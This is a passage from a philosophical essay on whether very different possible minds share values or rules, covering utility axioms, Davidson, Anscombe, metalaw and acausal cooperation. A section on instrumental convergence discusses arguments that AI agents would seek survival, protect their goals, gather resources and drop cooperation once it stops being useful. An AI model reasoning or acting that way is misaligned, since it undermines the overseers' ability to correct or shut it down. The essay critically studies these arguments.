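A visitor to the ward might once have had exactly the same burns. It might remember them perfectly, know that the patient's pain is just as awful, and be willing to do anything to avoid feeling it again, yet not care whether the patient's pain stops. Nagel would call this visitor unreasonable, but he says explicitly that unreasonable does not mean inconsistent. He thinks the visitor's position is like doubting that there is an external world, which nobody can prove self-contradictory but hardly anyone finds credible. So he argues that the visitor has a reason to want the patient's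 pain to stop, not that it must already want this.

One could object that nobody fully understands agony without being moved by it. Perhaps the visitor can't picture the burns vividly without feeling some distress, and will want that distress to end. But it can end its own distress by leaving the room, even if the agony continues.

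## Do consistency, useful means or intelligibility give all minds something in common?

The visitor to the hospital ward doesn't care about the patient's pain, but its preferences may be consistent. It may need money and shelter as much as the patient does, and it can explain itself to anyone who asks. Perhaps minds that value quite different things still have to be consistent, need the same tools, or have to make sense to one another.

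### Preferences that fit together

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions, or axioms, for consistent preferences between gambles, counting a sure thing as a gamble with only one outcome. *VNM Theorem*, a page on the online forum LessWrong, lists four:

- *Completeness.* Given any two gambles, the being prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
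- *Transitivity.* If it likes a first gamble at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, it likes the first at least as much as the third.
- *Continuity.* If it ranks three gambles as best, middling and worst, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good, in its eyes, as the middling one.
- *Independence.* If it prefers tea to coffee, it also prefers a coin toss for tea or a bun to a coin toss for coffee or a bun. The same goes for other prizes and other odds.

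If a being's preferences satisfy all four axioms, we can give each outcome a number, its utility, such that the being always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. The being need not know about these numbers. The theorem doesn't imply that it consciously wants to maximise them (Wikipedia, *Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem*, 2010).

The usual argument for obeying the axioms is that a being that breaks them can lose what it has through trades it is happy to make. Suppose a being prefers a cherry to an apple, a banana to a cherry, and an apple to a banana, which breaks transitivity. It has an apple and ten coins, and it will pay a coin to swap any fruit for one it prefers. A trader sells it a cherry for the apple and a coin, then a banana for the cherry and a coin, then the original apple for the banana and a coin. The being has its apple back but only seven coins, and after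 two more rounds it has one coin left. Philosophers call this a *money pump*. The textbook section *Preferences and Utility* points out that, with enough rounds, the loss can exceed any finite sum.

A being can avoid money pumps and still want almost anything. A saint might want as few torture victims as possible, while Caligula wants as many as possible. Suppose each must choose between 50 victims for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of no victims and a 40% chance of 100. The gamble averages 40 victims, so if both go by the average, the saint takes the gamble, Caligula takes the certain 50, and both satisfy all four axioms. If a being satisfies the axioms, a being with all its preferences reversed does too, because each axiom works equally well in both directions. So the axioms can't exclude any of the mirror-image minds that caused trouble when we tried to add up every possible mind.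 In *Problems of Rationality*, the philosopher Donald Davidson (2004) says that theories of this kind limit only the relations among preferences and rule out no particular preference.

Philosophers also dispute whether rationality requires the axioms. The theorem shows what follows if preferences obey them, but it gives no reason why they should. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, looks for such a reason and finds compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and a version of independence, but a weaker case for continuity. It does seem easy to violate continuity without being foolish. Someone might prefer two coins to one, yet refuse to run any risk of endless agony, however small, to get the second coin. She violates continuity because, for her, no gamble between two coins and endless agony is exactly as good as one coin.

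The being with circular tastes might also foresee the trader's offers and decide at the start to keep its apple, refusing even the first trade although it would rather have the cherry. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, explains the two main views about such plans. On the orthodox view, a rational agent works backwards from what its later self will want to do, so it can't count on a plan that its later self would abandon. Defenders of *resolute choice* think it should pick the best overall plan and stick to it, even if a later step stops looking best. If they are right, a determined being can keep both its circular preferences and its money. Gustafsson spends a full chapter arguing against them. Some pumps are also less dangerous than the fruit example. The online essay *Money pumping* distinguishes pumps that a trader can repeat immediately from weaker ones that extract money only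 once in each situation, which may never recur.

Even if Gustafsson is right, the conclusion applies only to rational beings, and a being with circular preferences among fruits can still feel pain. The rock-dweller presumably has no preferences between coin tosses, so it fails completeness. A being that satisfies the axioms also doesn't necessarily value consistency. A cat may always choose tuna over chicken and chicken over biscuits without caring whether its choices form a ranking.

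### Means to almost any end

A saint and Caligula could both use a million coins, the saint to build a hospital and Caligula to build a bigger dungeon. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom make a similar point about very intelligent machines. As Gallow explains, both think we should expect such a machine to want to survive, keep its present goals, improve itself and acquire resources, even if we know nothing about its final goals. Bostrom calls this *instrumental convergence*.

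An agent that wants only to calculate as many digits of π as possible has reason to keep existing and to acquire more computers, since both would let it calculate more digits. It also has reason to protect its present goal, because it would stop calculating if it came to prefer gardening. Most of this reasoning would still work if the goal were nursing the sick or torturing them. Armstrong compares these useful means to John Rawls's primary goods, which people have reason to want whatever else they want.

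Bostrom did not claim that every possible agent would want them. His statement, which Thorstad quotes in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, covers "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Agents outside that range are easy to describe. The being on its way to the lake wants only to dissolve, so once it reaches the edge it has no use for survival, wealth or a better mind. Smithies's Blob wants nothing, so it has no goal that these things could serve.

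A third being wants only that a certain comet should have crossed its sky last night, and it watched the comet do so. It doesn't have to protect what it has, as it would if it wanted a vase to stay unbroken, because nobody can undo last night's comet. Davidson, following the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey, thinks that we can't desire what we already know to be true, because we would give up nothing to make it true. On this view the comet-watcher is glad about the comet but has no desires left.

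Gallow also describes an agent that wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing the left button makes it want only to press the right one, and pressing the right button changes it back. The agent has no reason to preserve its goal, since it can pursue that goal only by changing it. Another agent wants to fetch you a quart of milk as soon as possible, and trying to get rich first would just delay the milk.

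### What would random desires favour?

These exceptions show that the useful means are not common to all minds, but the means might still be common to nearly all. Gallow thinks Bostrom moves too quickly from the claim that something would be useful to the claim that an agent will probably pursue it. Being a billionaire would help most of us get what we want, but few of us try to become one, because it would take too much time and we would probably fail. Thorstad separates the same two claims.

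Gallow tests the second claim by imagining an agent whose desires are set at random. For each way the world might go, we draw a number for how much the agent wants it. The draws are independent, and no outcome is likely to get a higher number than any other. We assume that the agent then chooses whatever best satisfies its desires on average. If it has just two options with different expected consequences, it is equally likely to prefer either. Its desires are therefore no more likely to favour continuing to exist than ceasing to exist.

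With three or more options, some choices become more likely than others. Suppose one option leads to a certain outcome, and each of two others is a fifty-fifty gamble between two outcomes, with all five outcomes different. If we draw the value the agent places on each outcome from the same bell curve, the agent has about a 37% chance of choosing the certain option and about a 32% chance of choosing each gamble. The average of two random numbers tends to be less extreme than a single random number, so a gamble is less likely than the certain option to come out either best or worst.

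Gallow finds two other tendencies. One is to choose options that leave more choices for later. Suppose one door leads to a single outcome, and another leads to a room with three more doors, each with a different outcome behind it. If the agent is equally likely to want any of the four outcomes most, there is a 75% chance that it will go through the second door. The other tendency is to preserve present desires, as Bostrom predicted. Gallow finds no general tendency to seek survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. Staying alive may keep more choices open. But if an agent is new and disruptive, its survival may also make the future harder to predict, and the tendency to leave less to chance would count against staying alive.

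These results depend on how we draw the desires. Animals get theirs from natural selection, which favours a wish to stay alive. Gallow also accepts that a machine trained for a task may well be more likely to want to do that task than something arbitrary. As we saw earlier, there is no obviously right way to weight all possible minds, so the lottery isn't clearly a fairer way to represent them.

Arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it is to promote a goal. The leading accounts explain promotion in terms of either probability or fit between an action and a goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin (2024) argues that neither kind of account supports the alarming conclusions.

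Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute the claim that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals, which is the part of Bostrom's list that did best in Gallow's test. They argue that an agent that gives up a goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to any goal it has. If a woman building a wall takes a pill that ends her interest in it, the unfinished wall is no failure by her own standards, because she no longer wants to finish it. She might refuse the pill because she thinks it would be wrong to abandon the wall, but they point out that the argument for instrumental convergence can't assume such moral reasons exist.

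However, she still wants the wall when she takes the pill, and she knows the pill will probably leave it unfinished. On the decision theory Gallow uses, she should judge the pill by what she wants when she takes it, so taking it is a mistake. Southan and colleagues seem to be right if instrumental rationality requires only that we take the necessary means to our current goals, but this requirement is weaker than Gallow's.

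### Why needing the same things can make matters worse

The agent that calculates π and the agent that counts grass don't object to each other's final goals. But they may fight if both need the same field, one to fill it with computers and the other to count its grass. They would be less likely to fight if they needed different things.

Each agent wants its own survival and wants resources for its own use, so these values are self-directed, like comfort on the raft. Bostrom thinks a powerful machine could therefore be dangerous to us even if it wanted only to calculate digits of π, because we might threaten it and are made of material it could use. But conflict isn't inevitable. Gallow notes that if power means the ability to achieve one's own ends, one agent can gain power without another losing any. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that an agent may want power without wanting it enough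 to destroy everyone else, just as a state can seek power and still care somewhat about the people of other states.

Different agents may also find it useful to cooperate, as the next section discusses. But an agent that values something only as a means has no reason to keep valuing it once it stops being useful. Armstrong says a machine skilled in cooperation would stop cooperating if doing so no longer served its purpose, and would stop accumulating resources if it found a better way to reach its goal.

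### Making sense of a stranger

Davidson argues that minds must share more than useful means. He thinks we can find beliefs and desires in another creature only if we find that it largely agrees with us about both what is true and what to value.

Suppose we meet a creature whose language nobody else knows. We can watch what it does, and perhaps tell which of its sentences it would prefer to be true, but we don't know what the sentences mean. It is hard to infer what the creature wants from its actions, because they also depend on what it believes. Davidson illustrates this with a climber who wants to see into the next valley. An easy mountain may or may not have a view, and a harder one certainly does. She values the easy climb with a view at 1, the easy climb without one at 0, and the hard climb at ½. She will choose the easy mountain if she thinks the chance of a view is better than even,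 and the hard one if she thinks it is worse. So if we know what she values, we can infer something about her beliefs from her choice. But if we know neither her values nor her beliefs, we can't tell whether she chose the hard mountain because she doubted the easy one had a view or because she loves hard climbs.

Davidson's solution is the *principle of charity*. We assume that the creature mostly believes what we would believe in its place and mostly wants what we would want. If it accepts a sentence whenever rain is falling nearby, we take the sentence to mean that it is raining. Davidson also describes how we could find the creature's expression for "not both" from its preferences among sentences alone. Words such as "and", "or" and "if" can be defined using "not both", so this would let us identify its basic logic, which would turn out to be much like ours. We can then discover particular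 disagreements with the creature only because we agree with it about so much else.

Davidson holds that all interpretation requires charity. He thinks we have no idea of what beliefs and desires are apart from what an interpreter could find. If we could not even in principle understand a creature in terms of our own beliefs and values, it would be "a creature without what we mean by 'thoughts'". He concludes that every creature with thoughts, values and speech shares our leading values. Lillehammer mentions in *Davidson on Value and Objectivity* that David Lewis found this sort of view "intelligible and interesting, but too good to be true".

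### How much would we have to share?

Even if we accept Davidson's account of the mind, there may be no single value that all minds share. Suppose we have ten leading values, and we meet ten creatures, each of which lacks a different one. Every creature shares nine of our ten values, which is probably plenty for us to understand it. Any two of them share at least eight. But none of the ten values is common to all the creatures, because each value is missing from one of them. Davidson's argument requires a large overlap between us and each creature we understand, but the overlap can be different each time.

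Some things may have to be in every overlap. Lillehammer thinks the best candidates are fairly formal requirements, such as basic logical consistency, choosing means that suit one's ends, and forming beliefs on all the evidence one has. The saint and Caligula can both meet these requirements. Davidson himself says ideas of fairness and justice have no special role in interpretation. Some of the desires in the overlap may also be self-directed.

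Davidson also expects people to agree more if they know all the relevant facts and fully understand one another. If two people disagree about whether a law is just, they must mean the same thing by "just", or they are only talking past each other. Davidson thinks this requires shared criteria that settle who is right. Lillehammer replies that the criteria may involve values. Whether it is right to compliment someone may depend on whether it will do him good, and we may not be able to tell that from the facts alone. The criteria may also leave new cases open, or competent speakers may disagree about what the criteria are. Communists, liberals and the Taliban all believe in justice, but this has not brought them much closer to agreement. If we say they have slightly different concepts of justice, they can still argue about which one to act on.

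### The saucer of mud

Hurley (2020), in *Davidson's Debt to Anscombe*, argues that Davidson follows the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe in thinking that a desire is partly a judgement about value. On this view, we can understand what someone wants only if we can see what they think is good about it. This is a version of the *guise of the good*, which Tenenbaum (2013), in *Guise of the Good*, describes as the view that an agent in some way thinks that whatever it desires or pursues is good.

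Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, imagines a man who says he wants a saucer of mud. When we ask what for, he says he just wants it. Anscombe thinks we can't understand him until he tells us what is desirable about having the mud. If he says he needs it for something else, we can ask what is desirable about that. But once he says what is desirable about it, such as that he enjoys it, it no longer makes sense to ask "What for?".

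The answer need not be morally good. One of Anscombe's examples is a Nazi who says that it befits a Nazi to spend his last hour exterminating Jews. From his answer we can understand what he sees in the killing, though we can still condemn him. Anscombe also denies that there is any one description that everybody must find attractive, because there are many kinds of good. Her argument therefore resembles the first section's claim that every sentient being values something or other, though hers covers only beings that want things.

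She does put some limit on the answers. *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) quotes her saying that what the agent has in mind must "really be one of the many forms of good", even if he is wrong to think that the mud has it. If the list of forms of good were fixed for all possible minds, this would substantially restrict what they could want. But our sense of what belongs on the list may come from human life.

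Yao (2019), in *The Undesirable & the Adesirable*, argues that human beings can want things without seeing anything good in them, but can't want just anything. If a man tells us that having a saucer of mud is good in itself, he meets the formal requirement to see it as good, but his desire still puzzles us. To understand him, we need to see something about having it that a human being could plausibly find attractive. These limits concern human desire, so they don't show what a creature with a very different nature could want.

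Lenman (2005), in *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah*, thinks that much of the puzzle comes from how the man words his request. When someone says he wants a fish, you can tell from the setting, such as a restaurant or a riverbank, whether he wants to eat it or catch it. Saucers of mud have no familiar use, so we can't work out in the same way what the man wants to do with one. But if he says he wants someone to bring him a saucer of mud and put it in his hands, we know exactly what he wants, and that is why we find him strange. Lenman also allows that a creature could have only one desire, to go on eating plankton, although it would probably never form the concept of a reason.

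Yao replies that this more precise request doesn't make the man intelligible in the way that matters for how we treat him. We would try to manage him or keep our distance, rather than argue with him or blame him as we might if he wanted something cruel. Yao may well be right about how we would react. But no one has shown that a being with a desire we can describe exactly is impossible, even if we would never know how to talk to it.

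### Impossible minds and unrecognisable ones

A being that loved its own agony might be very hard to recognise, because if it kept plunging its hand into boiling water, charity would encourage us to suppose that the water felt pleasant to it. But if it also told us that the water was agonising, avoided giving such pain to its friends, and otherwise spoke and behaved much as we do, we might reasonably accept that it had one very odd desire. Lillehammer says something similar about the man with the mud. Davidson's account allows strange individual desires if the rest of the mind is reasonably coherent and responds to the world in familiar ways. Caligula is even easier to interpret, since he may share our views about nearly everything except his victims.

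A mind with hardly any of our values is a more serious test. Suppose one being can understand another only if they share at least eight of their ten leading values. Our neighbours share eight with us. Their neighbours share eight with them but only six with us, and the next beings along share four with us. Five steps away are beings that share none of our values, although each being in the chain understands the ones next to it.

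Davidson could deny that the most distant beings understand each other, because we could not check. But we would have some evidence, since our neighbours could tell us what their own neighbours reported. If such reports allow us in principle to understand the distant beings, then we can understand beings that share none of our leading values. If they don't, Davidson has to explain why our inability to understand these beings directly means that they have no thoughts. He might insist that interpretation could never work with so little in common at the far end, but he would need an argument that covers all possible interpreters, not just human ones.

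Davidson's argument also leaves out many sentient beings. He thinks a creature has beliefs and desires only if it communicates with others and has the idea of being mistaken. This excludes the rock-dweller and the conscious hunter that has always lived alone without language. If he is right that such beings have no thoughts, they also have no values in his sense, but they are still sentient.

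## Could very different beings share rules for dealing with one another?

Beings that share none of our values might still share rules with us, just as drivers with different destinations keep to the same side of the road. Such rules could settle a dispute like the one on the raft without either party giving up what it cares about.

The best-known attempt to write such rules is *metalaw*. The American lawyer Andrew Haley proposed it in the 1950s, with extraterrestrials in mind, as law for all intelligent beings, whatever their nature.

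### Haley's replacement for the Golden Rule

*Making Outer Space Legal* (Radulescu, 2025) describes how Haley told the American Rocket Society in 1955 that existing law was made for humans. He said we should expect beings elsewhere to differ from us in kind, and that if we assumed they were like us, we would force our own ideas on them. Haley took inspiration from sixteenth-century Spanish jurists, who had defended conquered peoples by appealing to principles that don't depend on any government. His argument was also useful to the United States, which wanted its satellites to pass freely over other countries, because concern for extraterrestrials was one more reason to limit national claims to space.

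Haley developed the idea at a congress in Rome in 1956. The Golden Rule tells us to treat others as we would like to be treated, which works fairly well among humans because they mostly need the same things. But a well-meaning host who loves hot baths could kill a guest made of ice by giving it one. Haley therefore proposed "to treat others as they desire to be treated". He added that explorers should land on an inhabited planet only after the inhabitants had invited them and only once they knew that contact would injure neither side. He thought it would be better to destroy mankind than to break these two rules.

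Haley's objection defeats only a literal reading of the Golden Rule. A host who asks how he would want to be treated if he were made of ice will not run the bath. Applied this way, the Golden Rule gives much the same advice as Haley's rule.

Freitas (1979), in *Xenology*, reports several objections to Haley's rule. We may have to interact with beings to learn what they want, and the interaction could harm them. George Robinson, a specialist in space law, asked who would decide what counts as harm. If humans decide, the rule is as human-centred as the one it replaced, and if the aliens decide, humans have no say. S. W. Greenwood pointed out that, taken literally, the rule would require an astronaut to hand over his ship and crew to any alien who wanted them.

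### Fasan's eleven rules

In 1970 the Austrian jurist Ernst Fasan tried to derive a fuller code from Kant's universal-law principle. Freitas lists the results in descending order of importance:

1. Nobody may demand the impossible.
2. No race has to obey a rule if obeying it would amount to suicide.
3. All intelligent races have, in principle, equal rights and value.
4. Each has a right to self-determination.
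5. Each must avoid harming the others.
6. Each is entitled to its own living space.
7. Each may defend itself against harmful acts.
8. Preserving one race takes priority over developing another.
9. Whoever causes damage must repair it.
10. Races must keep their agreements.
11. Helping another race is an ethical principle but not a legal duty.

Fasan, for example, derives the equality of all races from their will to live and Kant's principle. A race with a will to live will not accept that it is inferior, and it cannot claim to be superior, because under Kant's principle every other race could then claim the same. The step about inferiority is doubtful, since a race could want very much to live and still believe that another race mattered more, as some people believe of angels.

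Fasan assumes that everyone the rules apply to is alive, is detectable by the others, and exists or acts in three-dimensional space. He also assumes that they have intelligence, consciousness, free will, empathy and at least a rudimentary will to live. These assumptions remove many hard cases. The being on its way to the lake has no will to live, and the rock-dweller has no use for a code of conduct. Caligula understands his victims' feelings perfectly, so he lacks empathy only if empathy includes sympathy. If it does, Fasan has left out the beings most likely to reject a duty not to harm others.

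In *The limits of Metalaw and the need for further elaboration*, the lawyer Korbitz (2010) raises the related problem that many people now expect our first contact to be with a machine, which might be intelligent without being sentient, free or mortal. A rule about suicide is hard to apply to a machine that keeps a thousand copies of itself. If the machine has no wishes about how we treat it, Haley's rule doesn't require anything of us.

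### Freitas's rules about disorder

Freitas welcomed Fasan's list but thought Kant's principle was the wrong foundation. Kant divides creatures into the rational and the non-rational, which ignores the possibility of minds of a qualitatively higher order than ours. Freitas thought the principle could not govern dealings between different orders of mind, just as it could not guide our dealings with beehives.

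Freitas starts instead from *entropy*, which is roughly a measure of disorder. Living things, whatever they are made of, use energy to build and maintain order in themselves. Freitas concludes that all living beings should act to minimise the total entropy of the universe. Three duties follow, in order of priority: don't destroy, preserve what exists, and create more order if you can do so without harm.

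These duties apply to all living things but do not make them equals. Beings that produce more order have greater rights and deeper responsibilities. A lesser race should willingly submit to what a greater one does to it if the information gained exceeds the disorder the lesser race suffers. This may seem reasonable to the greater race, but probably not to a lesser one, such as the bees in a hive.

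Physics also poses a problem for Freitas's principle. Living things create order inside themselves by giving off heat and waste, which increase disorder around them by more than the order they create. The best way to obey the principle literally might therefore be to have less life. More basically, even if every living thing builds order, it doesn't follow that it ought to, or that it cares about order anywhere else. The grass-counter, for example, might be happy for the rest of the universe to fall into disorder as long as the lawns survived.

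### Three beings in one cabin

Suppose three beings have to share the cabin of a spaceship. Ember wants it at 40°C and Frost wants it at −10°C, but there is only one thermostat. Thorn doesn't mind the temperature but wants the others to burn it, for no further reason. (If no being could want this, as some accounts of suffering imply, imagine that Thorn wants them to damage it painlessly.)

Under the literal Golden Rule, Ember turns the heat up, Frost turns it down, and Thorn starts burning everyone. Haley's rule is clearly better in one respect, because it requires Thorn to leave the others alone. But it requires Ember to turn the heat down and Frost to turn it up. They still can't both follow the rule, and it doesn't determine what the temperature should be.

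Bohlander (2021) makes this objection in general terms in *Metalaw*. If each side must give way to the other's wishes, the two duties cancel out whenever those wishes conflict. Metalaw also provides no judge to settle such disputes, so the parties have to compromise or fight.

Ember and Frost need some further value to reach a verdict. They could set the thermostat to 15°C if they thought it fair to split the difference, or take turns if they thought equal time was fair. The one who minds less could also give way, if they could compare how much they mind. If Frost would die above freezing and Ember would only shiver below it, extending Fasan's priority for preservation from races to individuals would mean keeping the cabin cold. But this assumes that survival matters more than comfort, and Ember may not agree.

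If the cold would kill Ember too, Fasan's rules don't resolve the conflict, because neither being has to accept a temperature that would kill it and each may defend itself against the other. Bohlander warns that the right of self-defence, combined with the priority of preservation, might justify exterminating another species.

Haley's rule requires the others to burn Thorn. But if Ember finds the idea of burning anyone horrible, the rule also requires Thorn to treat Ember as Ember wishes and not make Ember do it. Ember then has a duty to burn Thorn, who has a duty not to ask. Bohlander gives a grimmer example, adapted from the lawyer Patricia Sterns, in which humans have fought a war alongside aliens who customarily enslave and eat those they defeat. Haley's rule might require the humans to join in, but it would also forbid the aliens to ask them to.

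Fasan ranks self-determination above the duty to avoid harm, which seems to favour Thorn, though a right to decide what happens to oneself need not include a right to other people's help. Burning Thorn would harm it if harm means damage, but not if harm means going against a being's wishes. Under one of Freitas's rules, a race may destroy itself only if the universe gains more order than the race loses, so Thorn's wishes would hardly matter.

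The three therefore also need to know whether wishes or welfare should come first, whether refusing a request counts as treating someone badly, and perhaps whether Thorn would still want to be burned after careful reflection. A code can contain answers, but different possible beings would answer these questions differently.

### What beings with different aims can gain

Metalaw is a set of rules for how beings ought to treat each other. Another approach is to work out which rules they would have reason to follow, given what they already want.

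The agent that calculates π and the agent that counts grass need the same field. Suppose a day's use of the whole field is worth 10 to each of them. If both keep to their halves, each gets 5. If one raids the other's half while the other keeps to its own, the raider gets 9, after losing 1 to the trouble of raiding, and the other gets 0. If both raid, each has an even chance of getting the field but loses 3 in the fighting, so each gets 2 on average.

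Each agent does better by raiding, whatever the other does. It gets 9 instead of 5 if the other doesn't raid, and 2 instead of 0 if the other does. Yet if both raid, each gets 2, when each would have got 5 if neither had raided. This is called a *prisoner's dilemma*. Both agents would gain from a rule against raiding if they could rely on each other to keep it.

Very different beings may be able to share rules if they expect to meet again, even if neither cares about the other or about fairness. Suppose that once either agent raids, the other will raid every day from then on. The first raider then gains 4 on the first day and loses 3 on every later day they meet. If *p* is the chance, each day, that there will be another meeting, the expected number of later meetings is *p*/(1 − *p*). Respecting the boundary is at least as good as raiding if 3*p*/(1 − *p*) is at least 4, which means that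 *p* must be at least 4/7, or about 57%.

Conflict can harm even very powerful beings. GreaterWrong's *Values handshakes* quotes a passage in which the writer Scott Alexander imagines that humans build a machine to turn the universe into paperclips, while aliens in another galaxy build one to turn it into thumbtacks. If the machines fight when they meet, either could lose everything, both will put resources into weapons, and even the winner may end up badly weakened. Both might do better by agreeing to pursue a mixture of the two goals.

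### Agreement between beings that never meet

Some writers extend this argument to civilisations so far apart that they can never communicate. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) builds on the idea that in a prisoner's dilemma we should cooperate with someone who reasons enough like us, because our cooperating makes it more likely that they will too.

Suppose the payoffs are the same as before, but the choice is now whether to help or neglect the aims of a distant civilisation. If it reasons exactly as we do, it makes the same choice, so we get 5 by helping and 2 by neglecting. If there is only a chance *q* that it makes the same choice, helping gives us 5*q* on average and neglecting 2*q* + 9(1 − *q*). Helping is better when *q* is above 75%.

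This calculation treats our own choice as evidence about what the other civilisation will do. Under causal decision theory, we should consider only what our choice causes, so we should neglect a civilisation that is out of reach. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) notes that agents who reason causally won't cooperate in such cases, and that it would be foolish to cooperate with them. It also describes an imaginary, mystical "brand X" that makes its bearers cooperate with one another, though they need not cooperate with bearers of an otherwise identical brand Y. So even if many beings cooperated at a distance, they might form separate groups with nothing in common.

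*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) sets out the argument's other requirements. The universe must be large enough to contain agents whose choices are good evidence about each other's, and these agents must have different goals so that they can gain from trade. The need for similar reasoning limits the argument's reach, because the beings we most wanted to include are the least like us.

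Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, thinks such beings should look for norms that civilisations in general would accept, rather than make separate trades with particular partners. He calls this *acausal normalcy*, where "acausal" means that the beings have no causal contact. He says they could use proofs instead of the simulations that often appear in stories about acausal trade, in which each side simulates the other, including the other's simulation of it, and so on without end.

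We can illustrate this with a short result called Payor's lemma. Let *x* mean "every civilisation in the group keeps the norm", and let □ now mean "the group can prove that". Suppose that all of them will keep the norm if they can prove that □*x* → *x*, or in words, that if they can prove everyone keeps it, everyone does. Suppose also that they all know this about the group. Their shared starting point is then □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, and they can reason as follows:

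1. If *x* is true, then □*x* → *x* is true as well. (This is ordinary logic.)
2. So if they can prove *x*, they can prove □*x* → *x*.
3. By the starting point, it follows that □*x* → *x*.
4. They have now proved □*x* → *x*, which is exactly the condition for keeping the norm.
5. So *x* is true, and everyone keeps it.

Nobody has to go first or simulate anyone else. But the proof requires every member of the group to be already disposed to keep the norm on this condition, and that premise is false if even one civilisation will raid no matter what it can prove. The lemma also doesn't determine which norm to choose, since the same reasoning would work for an arbitrary norm such as painting every moon green.

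Critch's main suggestion is that civilisations would accept norms about respecting boundaries, such as cell membranes, skins, fences and national borders. Respecting a boundary means getting the consent of whoever is on the other side before crossing it. Such norms seem promising as shared rules because beings with very different aims could all want some control over what enters their territory. But Critch points out that humans often break them, and he strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey them.

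In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) uses the term *cosmic host* for any being or beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. He suggests that its members might come to share norms because they develop in similar ways, or because they take account of each other's likely choices. But someone has to decide how much each member counts. Bostrom mentions one vote per civilisation, one vote per unit of energy, and extra votes for the powerful, and says we should not insist on whichever seems fairest to us.

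The online essay *What can we say about the cosmic host* proposes that such beings might share norms of keeping their beliefs accurate, giving moral weight to everyone who can be wronged or harmed, making it a priority to reduce extreme suffering, compromising with their peers, and avoiding irreversible mistakes. It proposes these norms only for reflective, cooperative agents that care about what happens throughout the universe. Accurate beliefs would be useful to nearly all such agents, but it is less obvious why mutual advantage would lead them to prioritize reducing suffering, since those who suffer most may have nothing to offer in return.

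These norms would depend on which civilisations exist and how they reason, so they are closer to the collective criterion than to the universal one. Issawiki's page on Alexander's blog post *The Hour I First Believed* (2018) quotes a bolder suggestion, that sufficiently intelligent and reflective agents in all possible worlds should adopt one compromise set of preferences. The post came out on April Fool's Day and is only half serious. This compromise would come closer to the universal criterion, but it would still leave out beings that don't reflect, and it would face the problem of mirror-image minds.

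### Who has no reason to join

Arguments from mutual advantage presuppose that the parties are roughly equal in power, have something to trade, and care about how things turn out.

Suppose the agent that calculates π becomes so strong that it always wins, and loses only 1 in each fight. It will get 9 a day by raiding, whatever the grass-counter does, so it has no reason to settle for 5. If it dictates terms, the grass-counter may obey them, but *What can we say about the cosmic host* calls this domination, not a norm. Bohlander expects power to matter as much in dealings with extraterrestrials as it does between states. Bostrom thinks the strong can have moral reasons to hold back. For example, if everyone else in a sleeping compartment wants the window open, you may have reason to leave it open even if you could easily force it shut. This may well be right, but that reason to respect other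 people's wishes doesn't come from mutual advantage.

A weak party may still have something to offer. Vakoch (2007), in *Metalaw as a Foundation for Active SETI*, suggests that humans could tell an older civilisation what it is like to be young and vulnerable, which might be rare and valuable information. But some beings have nothing to trade because their aims are directly opposed. If the saint and Caligula care only about the number of torture victims, and both judge uncertain outcomes by the average number, then any change that pleases one displeases the other, and even ending a war between them can't benefit both. They can share rules only if Caligula also wants something else that the saint is able and willing to give him.

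Other beings don't care enough about the results. Smithies's Blob is indifferent to everything, and the comet-watcher already has all it wants. The being on its way to the lake might agree to a rule of safe passage, but it has no reason to keep any rule after it arrives. If Proximus counts each day only half as much as the one before, he will raid the field even if he is certain to meet his neighbour every day for ever, because ½ is less than 4/7. Agreements between beings that never meet also require concern for distant events, because a being that wants only its own comfort has nothing to gain from a civilisation that can't affect it.

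The rock-dweller cares about something, since it wants its ache to stop, but it can't threaten anyone, offer anything or keep a promise. More powerful beings might agree among themselves to protect it, perhaps by extending Critch's norm about boundaries to creatures that can't give consent. They would need a reason other than getting something from it in return.

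## Does a morality have to be shared by every possible mind to be universal?

Perhaps powerful beings ought to protect the rock-dweller even if they gain nothing by doing so. This could be true even if none of them believes it, and many people who call morality universal mean only something like this. The universal criterion is much stricter, because it requires every possible sentient being to hold the value, so it may not be a good account of universality.

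### Four things "universal" could mean

Someone who says it is universally wrong to be needlessly cruel could mean any of four things:

1. The statement "needless cruelty is wrong" is true whoever considers it.
2. It applies to every being, so no being may be needlessly cruel.
3. It gives every being a reason not to be needlessly cruel.
4. Every being accepts it.

Suppose Caligula whips a servant because he enjoys the screams. He doesn't accept that this is wrong, so the fourth claim is false. The first may still be true, because Caligula could be mistaken. The fourth could also be true while the first is false, because everyone could be mistaken.

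The other two claims are separate as well. It is true everywhere that drivers in France must keep to the right, but the rule doesn't apply to drivers in Tokyo. A rule can also apply to people without giving them a reason to obey it. A club's rule against singing at dinner applies even to a member who wants to be expelled, though he may have no reason to follow it. And people can have reasons they don't accept. If the building is on fire, a man who dismisses the alarm still has a reason to leave.

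The binding claim from the first section and Sinhababu's view that pleasure should please all moral perceivers are both closest to the second and third of these. Only the held version of the universal criterion requires the fourth.

The ordinary concept of morality doesn't seem to include the fourth claim. According to the philosopher Levy, we conceive of morality as objective, with demands that nobody can escape. Levy adds that we can describe this concept without deciding whether anything fits it, just as we can say what people mean by "God" without believing in one. People can't escape such demands by rejecting them, so the concept leaves room for people who do reject them.

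### Can a mind be wrong about value?

Moral realists think that minds can be wrong about value as they can about physics. A physicist who says that heavy stones fall faster than light ones in a vacuum is wrong, and would still be wrong if every other physicist agreed with her. As we saw, realists say that Caligula is wrong about value in the same way, so their view is consistent with the possibility of minds like his.

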